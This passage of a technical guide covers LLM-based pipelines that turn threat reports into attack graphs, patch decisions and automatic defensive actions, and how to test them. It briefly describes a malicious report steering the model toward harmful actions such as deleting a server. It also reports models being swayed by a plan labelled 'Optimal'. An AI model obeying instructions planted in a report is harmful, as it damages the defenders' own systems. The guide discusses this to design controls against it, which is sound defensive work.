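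Returning the planner's error messages raised the share of valid files by up to 49 percentage points and the share with a path by up to 41, depending on the model, but text similarity fell slightly. The planner can detect an undeclared variable, but not a false statement about the attack. If an attack needs a login and the model leaves that precondition out, the file is still valid and the planner finds a path more easily.

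It is hard to say how many of the paths were faithful, because the two measures of meaning gave very different results. The judging model seems lenient, since it approved 93.1 per cent of the files while the planner found a path in only 78.6 per cent. At least 14.5 per cent of all files were therefore approved but contained no usable attack. The similarity test may be too strict, since two experts can divide the same attack into different steps.

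The prompt also requires the model to fill gaps in a vague description with reasonable assumptions and to return PDDL without explanation, so a user can't tell which preconditions come from the CVE record and which are assumptions. A team could require each precondition to have a comment that quotes the supporting words or marks the precondition as an assumption. Each path also covers only one vulnerability, so it doesn't show how an attacker might use CVE-A to reach a second flaw inside the network.

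Attack graphs built from scanner results can also be valid without being correct. Stevanovic and Wachter (2026), in *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting*, built graphs for 54 web-hacking exercises from scanner results and rules that a language model had helped to write. Every exercise produced at least one graph with a path to the goal. On average, however, the graphs covered only 53.7 per cent of the vulnerability types in the exercise, and 83.9 per cent of the paths were unrelated to those types. A defender who worked through these paths would spend most of their time closing routes that don't matter.

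### A patch for the wrong flaw

Suppose a company runs both the file-transfer server and the VPN gateway from the invented report, and its staff can patch only one of them this week. From either device, an attacker needs one more step to reach the customer database, and that step succeeds half the time. The true probability that an attacker can exploit CVE-A is 0.4, and for CVE-B it is 0.1. The two paths therefore have these probabilities:

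CVE-A: 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20

CVE-B: 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05

The planner defines risk as the probability of the most likely attack path, on the assumption that the attacker will choose the best way in. A patch reduces the probability of exploiting a flaw to a tenth of its original value. Patching CVE-A lowers the probability of its path from 0.20 to 0.02, so the risk falls to 0.05, the probability of the path through CVE-B. Patching only CVE-B leaves the risk at 0.20.

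Suppose the model records CVE-B, mentioned only as background, as exploited in the March break-in, and a pipeline rule converts that status into a probability of 0.6. The planner then calculates 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for this path.

| Choice | True risk | Risk calculated from the wrong record |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Patch CVE-A | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Patch CVE-B | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The planner chooses CVE-B, which uses up the company's maintenance time and leaves its risk at 0.20, when a different choice could have lowered it to 0.05. Nobody is likely to notice, because the calculated risk fell from 0.30 to 0.20 and the final figure happens to be correct.

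The size of an error doesn't determine whether it does harm. In this example, the planner prefers CVE-B only if its recorded probability is above 0.4. A recorded value of 0.3 would have been three times the true value but still led to the right patch. If the model had left CVE-A out of the record, the planner would have chosen CVE-B even with a perfect estimate for CVE-B.

A team can use this to save reviewers' time by rerunning the planner with the lowest and highest plausible values for each doubtful field. If the plan stays the same, reviewing that field can wait. If it changes, as it does for CVE-B between 0.1 and 0.6, a person should read the passage before any patching.

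### How errors accumulate

The obvious way to estimate the reliability of a whole pipeline is to multiply the accuracies of its stages. If extraction is right for 90 per cent of records, labelling for 80 per cent and the conversion into PDDL for 90 per cent, the result is

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648.

This is correct only if the errors are independent. As many as 80 per cent of the final records could be right if the same difficult reports cause the errors at every stage, but only 60 per cent would be if each stage fails on different records.

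Shared errors have the opposite effect when one stage checks another, because a verifier that misreads the same sentences as the extracting model lets those errors through. Multiplying the stages' rates therefore tends to underestimate the reliability of a chain of steps with shared errors and overestimate the reliability of a safety check.

Published accuracies also tend to come from clean test data. A labelling stage may be right for 80 per cent of correctly extracted behaviours but hardly any of the others. Multiplying stage accuracies to estimate the accuracy of the whole pipeline therefore works only if each stage is measured on the actual output of the stage before it.

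Mezzi, Papotti and colleagues (2024), in *Risks of uncertainty propagation in AI-augmented security pipelines*, calculated how uncertainty spreads through a related kind of system. One program finds vulnerable code, a second repairs it, and the first then checks the repairs. If the repair program never damages good code, the share of flaws that the system fixes is

overall fix rate = repair rate × recall of the detector.

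The researchers collected 2,328 recall figures from 115 publications about AI-based detectors. The figures ranged from 0.07 to 1.00 and averaged 0.74. A repair program that fixes 90 per cent of the flaws it receives from a detector could therefore fix from 6 to 90 per cent of all the flaws in the code, depending on the detector's recall.

At the average recall, 1,000 vulnerable pieces of code would go through the system like this:

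- The detector finds 740 and misses 260.
- The repair program fixes 666 of the 740 and leaves 74 vulnerable.
- The detector checks again, finds 55 of those 74 and misses 19.

The final list shows 55 remaining flaws, but 334 remain. Most of the difference comes from the 260 that the detector missed at the start, because no later stage received them. A vulnerability that a language model fails to extract from a report is lost in the same way, since neither the labelling step nor the reviewer gets a record of it.

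The range from 6 to 90 per cent reflects how little is known and is not a forecast. Its lower end assumes the worst published recall. Other results in the same paper suggest a narrower range. When all the code starts out vulnerable, 11 to 40 per cent remains so, which means the system fixed 60 to 89 per cent. The wide range seems to use extreme values, while the narrower one seems to use averages.

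Mezzi and colleagues also examined AIBugHunter, a real tool whose developers had tested its detector and repair program separately but never together. Multiplying the published figures for detection (0.86) and repair (0.44) gives an overall rate of 0.38. If the detector's recall is treated as uncertain, the overall rate could be anything from 0.03 to 0.47. The system can't fix a larger share than its repair program does, so the top of this range must be slightly too high, probably because of chance in the simulation.

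### Correct records and poor decisions

Even with a correct attack graph, a language model may choose a poor set of protective measures. Malacaria and Zhang (2026), in *Structured but Fragile*, tested this on seven graphs of 6 to 30 nodes, based on documented kinds of attack such as ransomware, poisoned software updates and the theft of payment-card data. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok received each graph with a budget and a list of measures, and had to choose those that would leave the attacker the lowest chance of success. An exact solver computed the best answer, using the same definition of risk as the patching example.

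The models' choices were close to the best answer on the four simpler graphs but clearly worse on the more complex ones. Missing information may explain some of that gap, since the models received only a low, medium or high rating for each measure, while the solver used numbers.

The models also judged the plans. Versions current at the time, including ChatGPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated each plan from 1 (very bad) to 6 (excellent). The researchers then repeated the test with a misleading name on one plan, which swayed the models' ratings.

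| Plan | Name shown to the models | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Best plan | Neutral | 4.82 |
| Deliberately poor plan | Neutral | 1.76 |
| Deliberately poor plan | "Optimal" | 3.44 |

The name alone nearly doubled the poor plan's rating. When the prompt told the models to judge how far each plan reduced the risk, the poor plan scored higher in 26 per cent of comparisons than the best plan had scored under a neutral name. The share rose to 43 per cent with a vaguer prompt about strengths and weaknesses, and to 71 per cent when the models also gave numerical scores instead of verbal grades.

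More complex graphs made the ratings less reliable, even without misleading names. The correlation between a plan's rating and its calculated risk would be −1 if the models always preferred the safer plan. It was −0.87 on the simplest graph and only −0.27 on the most complex one. Of the four models' plans, Claude's had the lowest risk but received the lowest ratings, apparently because Claude had combined measures that look weak individually.

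"Optimal" here means the best answer within the graph. In one version of the test, the models preferred a plan based on encrypting card data, which covered the attack paths less well than other plans. Encryption is a recognised protection against card theft, so a practitioner might agree with the models and conclude that the graph was wrong. That objection doesn't apply to the naming test, in which the same plan received a different rating.

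A pipeline should therefore give plans neutral names such as "plan 3", not "recommended", before a model or a person compares them. It should also have a solver calculate the risk. When Malacaria and Zhang asked each of the four models to write such a solver, every answer the programs returned was optimal, but two of the four ran out of time on some of the larger graphs. A purpose-built solver can typically handle 20,000 nodes in under four minutes. Plan names don't affect a solver's result, but it would still have chosen to patch CVE-B in the example above, because it calculates from the 0.6 without checking it.

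### How long a defender can wait

Checking a record takes time, and how much that delay matters depends on how fast attackers move. Published figures for attacker speed differ widely because they measure different things.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| VulnCheck: median time from publication of a CVE to exploitation | 80 days in the first half of 2026 |
| Rapid7: median time from publication to a KEV listing | 5 days, down from 8.5 |
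| Mandiant: average time from patch to exploitation | −7 days |

Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* reports the Rapid7 figure, which covers only flaws that reached the KEV catalogue. Czarniak (2026), of the security company Mandiant, explains that the company's number is negative because attackers often exploit a flaw a week before a patch exists. In those cases faster patching can't prevent the first attacks, so a defender has to restrict access to the product or disconnect it.

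The median of 80 days is a dangerous guide to how long a review may take, because attackers can exploit flaws in devices at the edge of a network much sooner. Greig describes CVE-2026-1731, a flaw in BeyondTrust software, which one group of attackers was exploiting within four days of its disclosure and five more groups within seven.

A published patch can also help attackers, because comparing the old code with the new shows where the flaw was. Google has found an AI tool built to analyse patches and generate exploits from them (Laurente-Ticong, 2026, *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*). The danger to unpatched systems may therefore rise on the day the patch comes out.

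Attackers have begun to automate the rest of their work too. In its alert *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (30 November 2026), CISA says it has responded to numerous incidents in which attackers used programs such as ARTEX, which rely on language models to carry out stages of an attack. The victims included federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA stresses that these programs exploit the same kinds of vulnerability with the same techniques as before, but faster and against more organisations.

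A person can still make some of the decisions. If attackers need four days, a company can wait an hour for an administrator to approve a patch, but leaving the record in a queue for a week is too slow. Automating every step before the approval, such as finding the affected machines, fetching the patch and testing it, saves the most time. Containing an intruder who is already in the network is different, because the intruder can move to another machine while a request for approval is waiting.

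### A gate for each action

A confidence threshold that suits one action can be reckless for another. Let p be the probability that the record is right, W the harm from acting on a wrong record, and D the harm from waiting for a review when the record is right. Acting at once does less harm on average if

p × D > (1 − p) × W, or p > W / (W + D).

Suppose a new detection rule would waste one hour of an analyst's time if it were wrong, while delaying it would do as much harm as losing four hours. The threshold is 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2, so even a doubtful record justifies adding the rule. If blocking a business partner's domain by mistake would do 19 hours' worth of harm and delaying the block only one hour's worth, the threshold is 0.95. During an attack through that domain, a delay might also do 19 hours' worth of harm, and the threshold would fall to 0.5.

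The formula assumes that the reviewer would catch the error and that p is well calibrated. A model's stated confidence usually isn't, so p has to be estimated from checked records of the same type. The harm is also hard to estimate, but a rough comparison is often enough to rank the five common actions.

| Action | How to undo it | Harm if the record is wrong | Harm from delay | Suggested gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
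| Open a ticket | Close it | A few minutes of an analyst's time | Nobody looks at the flaw | Automatic |
| Add a detection | Switch off the rule | False alarms that hide real ones | An attack goes unnoticed | Automatic after a trial on old logs |
| Block an address | Remove the block, though lost traffic doesn't return | Customers or partners lose access | Attackers keep their connection | Automatic for a limited time, except for shared or important addresses |
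| Install a patch | Restore the old version, which may be slow and unsafe | An outage, or time taken from a more urgent flaw | Attackers use the flaw | Automatic preparation, then a person's approval for important systems |
| Isolate a machine | Reconnect it | Work stops, perhaps for the whole company | The intruder reaches other machines | Automatic for ordinary computers on strong local evidence, otherwise a person |

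These gates are a starting point, and no study has compared them. A hospital and a software company would rightly set them differently.

Each gate should check only the fields that its action uses. A wrong ATT&CK label matters for a detection rule but hardly affects the decision to patch, which depends on the product, the version and the exploitation status. Requiring a high score for the whole record would hold back a good patch because of a doubtful technique label.

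Whether to automate **blocking an address** depends mainly on who controls it. An address that belongs to a large hosting company may serve thousands of other customers. Some addresses, such as those of payment providers and the defending company's own offices, can go on a list that the pipeline must never block automatically. This list protects against mistakes and against attackers who publish a false report to make the company cut off its own partners.

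**Patching** needs a second check, for decisions to defer a fix. CISA explains that the federal patching directive lets agencies defer work on lower-risk flaws. If a record fails to mark CVE-A as exploited, a program that follows these rules moves the flaw from the urgent list to a later one without an alert. The pipeline should defer a flaw automatically only after it has looked up every field the rule uses, and it should send the flaw to a person if any of those fields is marked "unknown".

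More organisations will soon depend on these fields. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for the US government, makes corresponding rules mandatory by 7 December 2026 (FedRAMP, 2026). CISA also encourages organisations outside the government to adopt similar policies (Inside Privacy, *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*).

**Isolation** of a server should require evidence from the server itself, such as an unexpected script in its logs, and should never follow from a threat report alone. The report on the logistics company shows that attackers exploited CVE-A there, but not whether they are inside another company's server. Defenders can use the report to set what the detection software looks for, and a match in the logs can then trigger the isolation.

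CISA's November alert offers some official support for deciding such matters in advance. It advises organisations to designate authorised users to carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions" during an incident, and to rehearse their response plans. Where patching isn't immediately possible, it recommends removing the system or adding other protections. The alert refers to users and doesn't discuss whether a program may act in their place, so it can't serve as permission for unattended isolation. Its approach still suits automation well because people decide before an incident which actions are acceptable and under which conditions, although the record that triggers a preapproved action may still be wrong.

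Czarniak warns that giving AI agents extensive rights before an organisation has mature procedures for them creates new risks. The model that reads reports therefore shouldn't be able to change the firewall. It can propose an action, and a simple separate program can check the proposal against the list of approved actions. If a malicious report causes the model to propose something else, such as deleting a server, the program has no command for it.

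### Limits, expiry and rollback

Every automatic action needs a record of its own, with an end date and instructions for undoing it:

```json
{
  "action": "block domain",
  "target": "value-7",
  "depends_on": ["claim-12"],
  "approved_by": "standing rule 3",
  "started": "2026-04-02T10:00",
  "expires": "2026-04-03T10:00",
  "stop_if": "more than 5 staff report a blocked page",
  "undo": "delete firewall rule 4417"
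}
```

The link to the claim makes later corrections possible. If the publisher retracts the report, the pipeline can find every block, rule and patch order that depended on it. Without the link, a firewall rule can stay in place for years after the reason for it is gone, since few administrators will delete a rule that nobody can explain.

The expiry date limits the damage from errors that nobody notices. The block ends after a day unless a new check confirms the claim or a person extends it. Its expiry exposes the company again if the domain still belongs to attackers, so the pipeline should run the check before then and alert someone if it can't. Detection rules can last longer because they don't interrupt anyone's work. An order to install a patch should also expire, so that the pipeline looks up the fixed version again before a delayed installation.

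A staged rollout limits the harm from a bad action. The pipeline can install a patch on a test machine, then on a few less important servers, and continue only if they work normally for a set time. For an urgent flaw, the stages can last an hour instead of a week. Limiting the number of actions per hour also reduces harm. If a model mistakes a list of 400 harmless domains for the attackers' own, a limit of 20 blocks an hour gives people time to notice the mistake.

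Undoing an action isn't always safe. Removing a mistaken block restores the earlier situation, apart from the traffic lost in the meantime. But uninstalling version 4.2 of the file-transfer server because it causes crashes would bring back the version that attackers broke into in March. The rollback plan for that patch must therefore include another protection, such as closing the server to the internet until the vendor releases 4.3.

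## Testing the pipeline before and after deployment

The gate for each automatic action depends on how often the pipeline's records are right. A team has to measure this on its own reports, because published scores depend heavily on the test material and the scoring rules.

### Why published scores don't carry over

Mezzi and colleagues pointed out that several published scores come from short excerpts instead of full reports. *CyberThreat-Eval*, a Microsoft benchmark, measures the effect of length more directly. Four models classified 488 articles by whether they deserved an analyst's attention, once from a short description and once from the full text. With the full text, all four selected more irrelevant articles, and GPT-4o's precision fell from 0.36 to 0.30.

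Testing on short excerpts makes scores look too high, while an answer key that lists only the main items, like Qian's, makes them look too low. A published precision may therefore overstate or understate what another team would get on its own reports, and the team can't tell which from the number alone.

### One set of answers, scores from 0.16 to 0.70

Suppose a model returns (APT29, uses, Cobalt Strike) and the answer key has (APT29, deployed, Cobalt Strike Beacon). Cobalt Strike is a commercial tool for simulating attacks that real attackers also use, and Beacon is the part that runs on the victim's machine. The matching rule determines whether the model's answer counts as correct.

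Many papers don't state their matching rule. Hakim and Song (2026), in *Ranked by the Matcher*, read the publications on 12 extraction systems and benchmarks and could reconstruct the rule for only five. Three more named a general method without its settings, and four gave no rule. Qian cites this as evidence that five systems could be rerun, but Hakim and Song didn't rerun any. Only one person classified the papers, and some rules may appear only in the published code.

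To measure how much the scoring rule matters, the researchers took stored outputs from ten systems for the same 50 reports and scored them under eight rules. All ten systems had used the same language model. The rule changed which system scored higher in 11 of the 45 pairs. GraphRAG, for example, scored 0 when everything had to match exactly and 0.41 when the rule ignored the relation between the two names. The researchers' own program produced one set of answers for 149 reports, and its F1 ranged from 0.16 to 0.70 depending on the rule.

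Strict rules reject many good answers. In 378 cases that human reviewers had judged, the strictest rule missed 40 per cent of the matches they accepted. No rule based on wording or similarity agreed with the reviewers more than 71 per cent of the time. A language model acting as judge agreed with them in 86 per cent of cases, but Hakim and Song caution that such judges did badly in a biomedical test.

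Loose matching rules can hide dangerous errors. Hakim and Song's rule accepts two names if one contains the other, which works for Cobalt Strike and Cobalt Strike Beacon but would also accept "version 4" for "version 4.2". A team can avoid both problems by choosing a rule for each field. CVE numbers, hashes and versions have to match exactly, while a maintained list of aliases can handle group names. In one of Qian's comparisons, such a list raised DeepSeek's precision for groups from 0.39 to 0.57 without changing its answers.

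The program also has to compare each record with the key for the same report. Some test software puts all reports into one list, so a wrong answer for one report can match a right answer for another. In Hakim and Song's data, this inflated the number of correct answers by 6.4 per cent. Their own software had the same fault until they audited it.

### Test questions in the training data

Security benchmarks and training collections often use the same public material, according to *MiST* (2026), a paper on training security models. Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, searched several public training collections for benchmark questions. One, Primus-Reasoning, contained between 73 and 92 per cent of CTIBench's questions on weakness types and severity, depending on the search method. Its developers built it from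 CTIBench tasks, so anyone who trains a model on it can no longer use those tasks as a fair test.

The effect of prior exposure to test material on scores varies. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports an average gain of 10.8 points on mathematics and science questions in an extreme case, where a small model trained on three copies of the test questions. *PentestEval* (2025), a benchmark of hacking tasks, found no consistent advantage on vulnerabilities that were public before a model's training ended.

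*Test of Time* (2025) describes how a team can check its own model by comparing scores on reports from before and after the training cut-off. A drop on the later reports is a warning sign, though those reports may just be longer or harder.

### A perfect score from two answers

The software around the model can change a score even more than the test material. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) examined eight security benchmarks, with 23 tasks and 48,662 questions, and ran ten models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and four specialised security models. They traced each benchmark from the questions and prompt to the final score, changing one setting at a time where they could, and found 15 kinds of fault.

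| Benchmark and model | Fault | Reported | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedSage-Bench, Qwen3.6 | The software stopped the model at its first line break, before it had answered | 0% | 85.9% |
| SecEval, GPT-5.4 | The service rejected the limit of five tokens, and the software took letters from the error messages as answers | 0.3% | 81.4% |
| CTIBench weakness types, Gemma-4 | The software left out answers it couldn't read | 100% | 0.2% |

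In the CTIBench case, the software could read only two of Gemma's 1,000 answers, and both were right. Gemma scores 100 per cent if only those two answers count and 0.2 per cent if the other 998 count as wrong, but neither score is a useful measure of the model's ability. Under a common set-up with a better method of reading answers, Gemma scored 70.9 per cent.

Berriche and colleagues then applied this set-up to all eight benchmarks. Nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark. On the smallest benchmark, which has 100 questions, all four specialised security models fell three to seven places. A team that chose one of them for its original rank might have picked a model that happened to suit the benchmark's software. The common set-up also involves debatable choices, such as whether a partly correct answer earns credit, so its rankings aren't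 definitive either.

Answer keys also contain mistakes. The researchers used an automated search to check 998 questions where most models disagreed with the key, and found the key wrong in 238. They checked only these suspicious questions, so the error rate across the benchmarks is probably much lower. If several models agree on an answer that differs from a team's own key, the team should reread the report before marking the answer wrong.

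### Testing models on analysts' daily work

CyberThreat-Eval tests language models with tasks from the work of Microsoft's threat intelligence team, whose analysts select articles, search for further sources and write a report. Most other security benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, which analysts rarely face. Experts supplied the reference answers for most of CyberThreat-Eval's tasks. The researchers tested GPT-4o, o3-mini and two models with extra training on Microsoft's security data.

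| Task | Material | Results across the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Select relevant articles | 488 articles | Recall 0.91–1.00, precision 0.27–0.40 |
| Assign a priority | The accepted articles | 55–60% matched the analysts' score |
| Find further sources | 55 articles | 0.2–3.5 useful pages per article |
| Extract indicators such as addresses and hashes | 1,310 indicators | Precision 0.69–0.88 |
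| Label ATT&CK techniques | 1,565 labels | Precision 0.18–0.35, recall 0.14–0.23 |
| Describe the attackers | 412 articles | Accuracy 1.5–3.7 out of 5 |
| Explain the cause of the incident | 412 articles | Accuracy 3.5–4.6 out of 5 |

The published rates for article selection imply that the analysts had accepted 99 of the 488 articles. GPT-4o, given the full texts, selected all 99 but also about 227 others, so using it as a filter would have reduced the number of articles the analysts had to read by only a third.

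The benchmark also measures time and computing resources. o3-mini was more precise than GPT-4o on technique labels but took about six times as long. The models' descriptions of attackers were often too thin for an analyst to use. The models also made technical mistakes. One reported the identifier of a software revision as the hash of a malicious file, and another gave a real ATT&CK number with the wrong name. A lookup that checks only whether the number exists would miss the second error.

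Common measures of text quality can miss what analysts need. In one example, two summaries of the same attack scored almost equally on similarity to the source, and the shorter one shared slightly more of the source's wording. Analysts found the shorter summary too sparse and preferred the longer one, which gave more background on the attackers.

*CyberThreat-Eval* also has weaknesses. The models it tested are old, and the results don't include recall for indicators, so they don't show how many malicious addresses a model missed. GPT-4o graded the written descriptions, including its own. It agreed with experts in more than 95 per cent of cases, but only after the researchers revised its instructions twice. The paper attributes a 26-point gain in indicator precision to Microsoft's review system, but that figure is doubtful because the paper's results table shows gains of only 2 to 5 points.

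### A test on the team's own reports

A useful test set consists of full reports as the pipeline receives them, including menus, damaged PDF text and appendices. The team draws them at random from its usual sources and includes some that contain no vulnerabilities. Both the report and the attack should date from after the model's training cut-off, since a new report may describe an old attack. Reports the team used to improve its prompt belong in a separate set.

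Before anyone labels a report, the team writes down what counts as involvement in the incident. For vulnerabilities, the rule could be:

> A vulnerability counts as "exploited in this incident" only if the report states that the attackers exploited it in the break-in under investigation. If the report describes this as likely or suspected, the correct label is "unclear". It is not enough that the same group used the vulnerability elsewhere or that the same bulletin mentions it.

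This rule includes CVE-A and excludes CVE-B and CVE-C. Two annotators then label each report separately, without seeing the model's output, and give every vulnerability a role. A third person settles disagreements. Trained annotators often disagree about ATT&CK techniques, so the answer key can accept two labels where the text supports both.

A single F1 would hide which part of the pipeline needs work, so each kind of error gets its own score.

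| Error | What to count | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Values with no support in the source | All values the model returned |
| Outdated fact | Values that a newer source had already replaced | All values that can change |
| Background mention | Background items recorded as part of the incident | All background items in the reports |
| Wrong technique label | Labels the annotators rejected | All labels the model returned |
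| Omission | Items missing from the record | All items in the key |
| No usable answer | Blocked, empty or unreadable outputs | All reports |

The last row prevents a repeat of Gemma's perfect score. The team should also mark each error that would trigger a wrong action or prevent a necessary one. These errors matter most for automation, and the team can't infer their number from the overall error rate. In the tests by Haque and colleagues, for instance, a few missed techniques led to a much larger gap in security controls.

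Berriche and colleagues recommend storing the raw outputs along with the settings that produced them. The team can then try a stricter matching rule without running the model again. A record of one test could look like this:

```json
{
  "task": "roles of vulnerabilities",
  "model": "exact name and version",
  "run_at": "2026-12-04T09:00",
  "prompt_version": 14,
  "max_output_tokens": 4000,
  "stop_sequence": null,
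  "matching": "exact CVE number and role",
  "reports": 300,
  "unreadable_answers": 4,
  "unreadable_counted_as": "wrong",
  "raw_outputs_stored": true
}
```

### Planted cases

A random sample may contain no withdrawn CVE and no revised bulletin, so the team has to add examples of both. It runs these cases on a copy of the pipeline that can't reach the real firewall.

- **A withdrawn CVE.** The pipeline processes a report and opens a patch ticket. The team then changes the CVE record in the test catalogue to "rejected". The pipeline should mark its own record and cancel the ticket or, if the number was a duplicate, move the ticket to the valid number.
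- **A revised advisory.** The pipeline receives the vendor's bulletin of 12 March, which gives 4.2 as the fix for CVE-A, and then the edition of 19 March, which gives 4.3. The new record should contain 4.3, and any pending order to install 4.2 should stop.
- **A background mention.** The team adds a sentence about another vulnerability and states that it played no part in the incident. The pipeline should label it "mentioned only". DeepSeek sometimes failed Qian's version of this test.

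The third case needs a counterpart in which the added sentence states that the attackers did exploit the vulnerability. Otherwise, a pipeline that labels everything as background would pass. The team should report results from all planted cases separately from the random sample, because they show whether the pipeline can handle a problem, not how often the problem occurs.

### What 300 cases without an error prove

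Suppose the team checks 300 independent cases and finds no harmful error. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest rate still compatible with it at 95 per cent confidence is the one for which this chance is 5 per cent:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01.

The true rate could therefore still be about 1 per cent. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases. A pipeline that takes 100 automatic actions a day could make about one harmful mistake a day and still have passed this test.

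| Cases without a harmful error | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single harmful error among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6 per cent. The number of cases a team needs depends on the action. If the records used to block a partner's domain must be right 95 per cent of the time, 59 cases without an error are enough. An action that could stop a hospital's computers needs far more cases, or a person's approval.

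The cases have to be independent. Three hundred CVE numbers from 20 reports aren't independent, because one misread heading can produce 15 wrong roles at once. The simplest solution is to draw one item at random from each of 300 reports. The calculation also assumes that the annotators notice every harmful error. If they catch only half, the limit doubles to 2 per cent.

At 20 minutes per report, this would take two annotators a combined 200 hours. A team with less time can start with the one or two actions it most wants to automate and leave the others to people until it has enough cases.

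### Sampling accepted records

After deployment, reviewers mainly see the records that the pipeline has flagged, so they learn little about the ones it accepted. Suppose the pipeline accepts 900 records in a week and flags 100. Reviewers check all 100 flagged records and find 30 errors. They also check a random 90 of the accepted records and find two. At that rate, the 900 accepted records contain about 20 errors, so about two in five of the week's errors went into use unnoticed. With only two errors in the sample, the real number could be anywhere from about 2 to 70, but the estimate becomes more precise as reviewers add samples from later weeks.

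The number of automatic flags is a poor substitute for this sample. In Hakim and Song's program, an automatic check flagged 75 entities as having the wrong type, while about 600 disagreed with the answer key. A fall in the number of flags can mean that the records have improved or that the check has stopped detecting errors.

The sample should also include reports from which the pipeline extracted nothing, because omissions don't appear among the accepted records. To catch outdated facts, reviewers have to look up the current source.

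### Retesting after a change

A pipeline needs another test after a change of model or prompt, and smaller changes can matter as much. Hakim and Song ran the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, on their own computer and through an outside service, with the same prompt and automatic checks. The checks lowered precision on the local output and raised it on the service's output. They tested only one model this way, but the result shows that a team can't assume its checks will still help after moving a model to another provider.

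The pipeline also needs testing on each new source, because sources differ in layout and conventions. A pipeline that does well on incident reports may wrongly record every flaw in a monthly bulletin as exploited. When a new version of ATT&CK comes out, at least the technique labels need to be tested again.

The safest way to introduce a change is to run the old and new versions side by side for a while, with only the old one allowed to act. The team then compares the records as well as the scores. In one of Hakim and Song's experiments, a processing step changed 54 of 1,571 extracted statements, but the score stayed the same to four decimal places.

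Some differences will be due to chance. Running one version repeatedly shows how much its output varies, and setting the model's randomness low may not prevent this variation. Hakim and Song found that one provider's model reproduced less than two-fifths of its own statements when they repeated a prompt at a low setting. The team also has to keep adding recent reports to the test set, because a newer model may have seen the existing ones in training.

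### Tracing a correction and switching automation off

When a reviewer corrects a record, the team has to find everything that depended on it. If the record wrongly linked CVE-B to the March break-in, that could include a patch order, a detection rule and a STIX file that a partner has already downloaded. The links stored with each action make this search possible, but the team should rehearse it by having someone change one claim in the test copy and measure how long the others take to find and undo every consequence. The team should also check other records with the same source, model and prompt version, because they may contain the same error.

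The team also needs to decide in advance when to stop automatic actions. The limits below are examples to adjust.

| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| A wrong record causes a harmful automatic action | Pause that type of action and look for records with the same fault |
| Reviewers find seven or more errors in a weekly sample of 60 | Pause actions that tolerate an error rate of 5% |
| The pipeline can't reach the KEV catalogue for a day | Stop automatic decisions to defer a patch |
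| Unreadable answers, or items per report, suddenly double | Hold new records until someone finds the cause |
| The provider replaces the model without notice | Send records to people until the new version passes the test |

The limit of seven allows for random variation between samples. If the true error rate is 5 per cent, a sample of 60 contains three errors on average, and seven or more in about 3 per cent of weeks. A limit of four would stop the pipeline in roughly one week out of three, and staff would soon learn to ignore the limit.

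The switch that stops automation has to work without the language model, and the person on duty must be allowed to use it without asking. Once automation stops, records pile up, and temporary blocks may expire while attackers still control the addresses, so someone has to review the active blocks first. Before automation restarts, the team adds the failed case to the test set and runs the whole test again.
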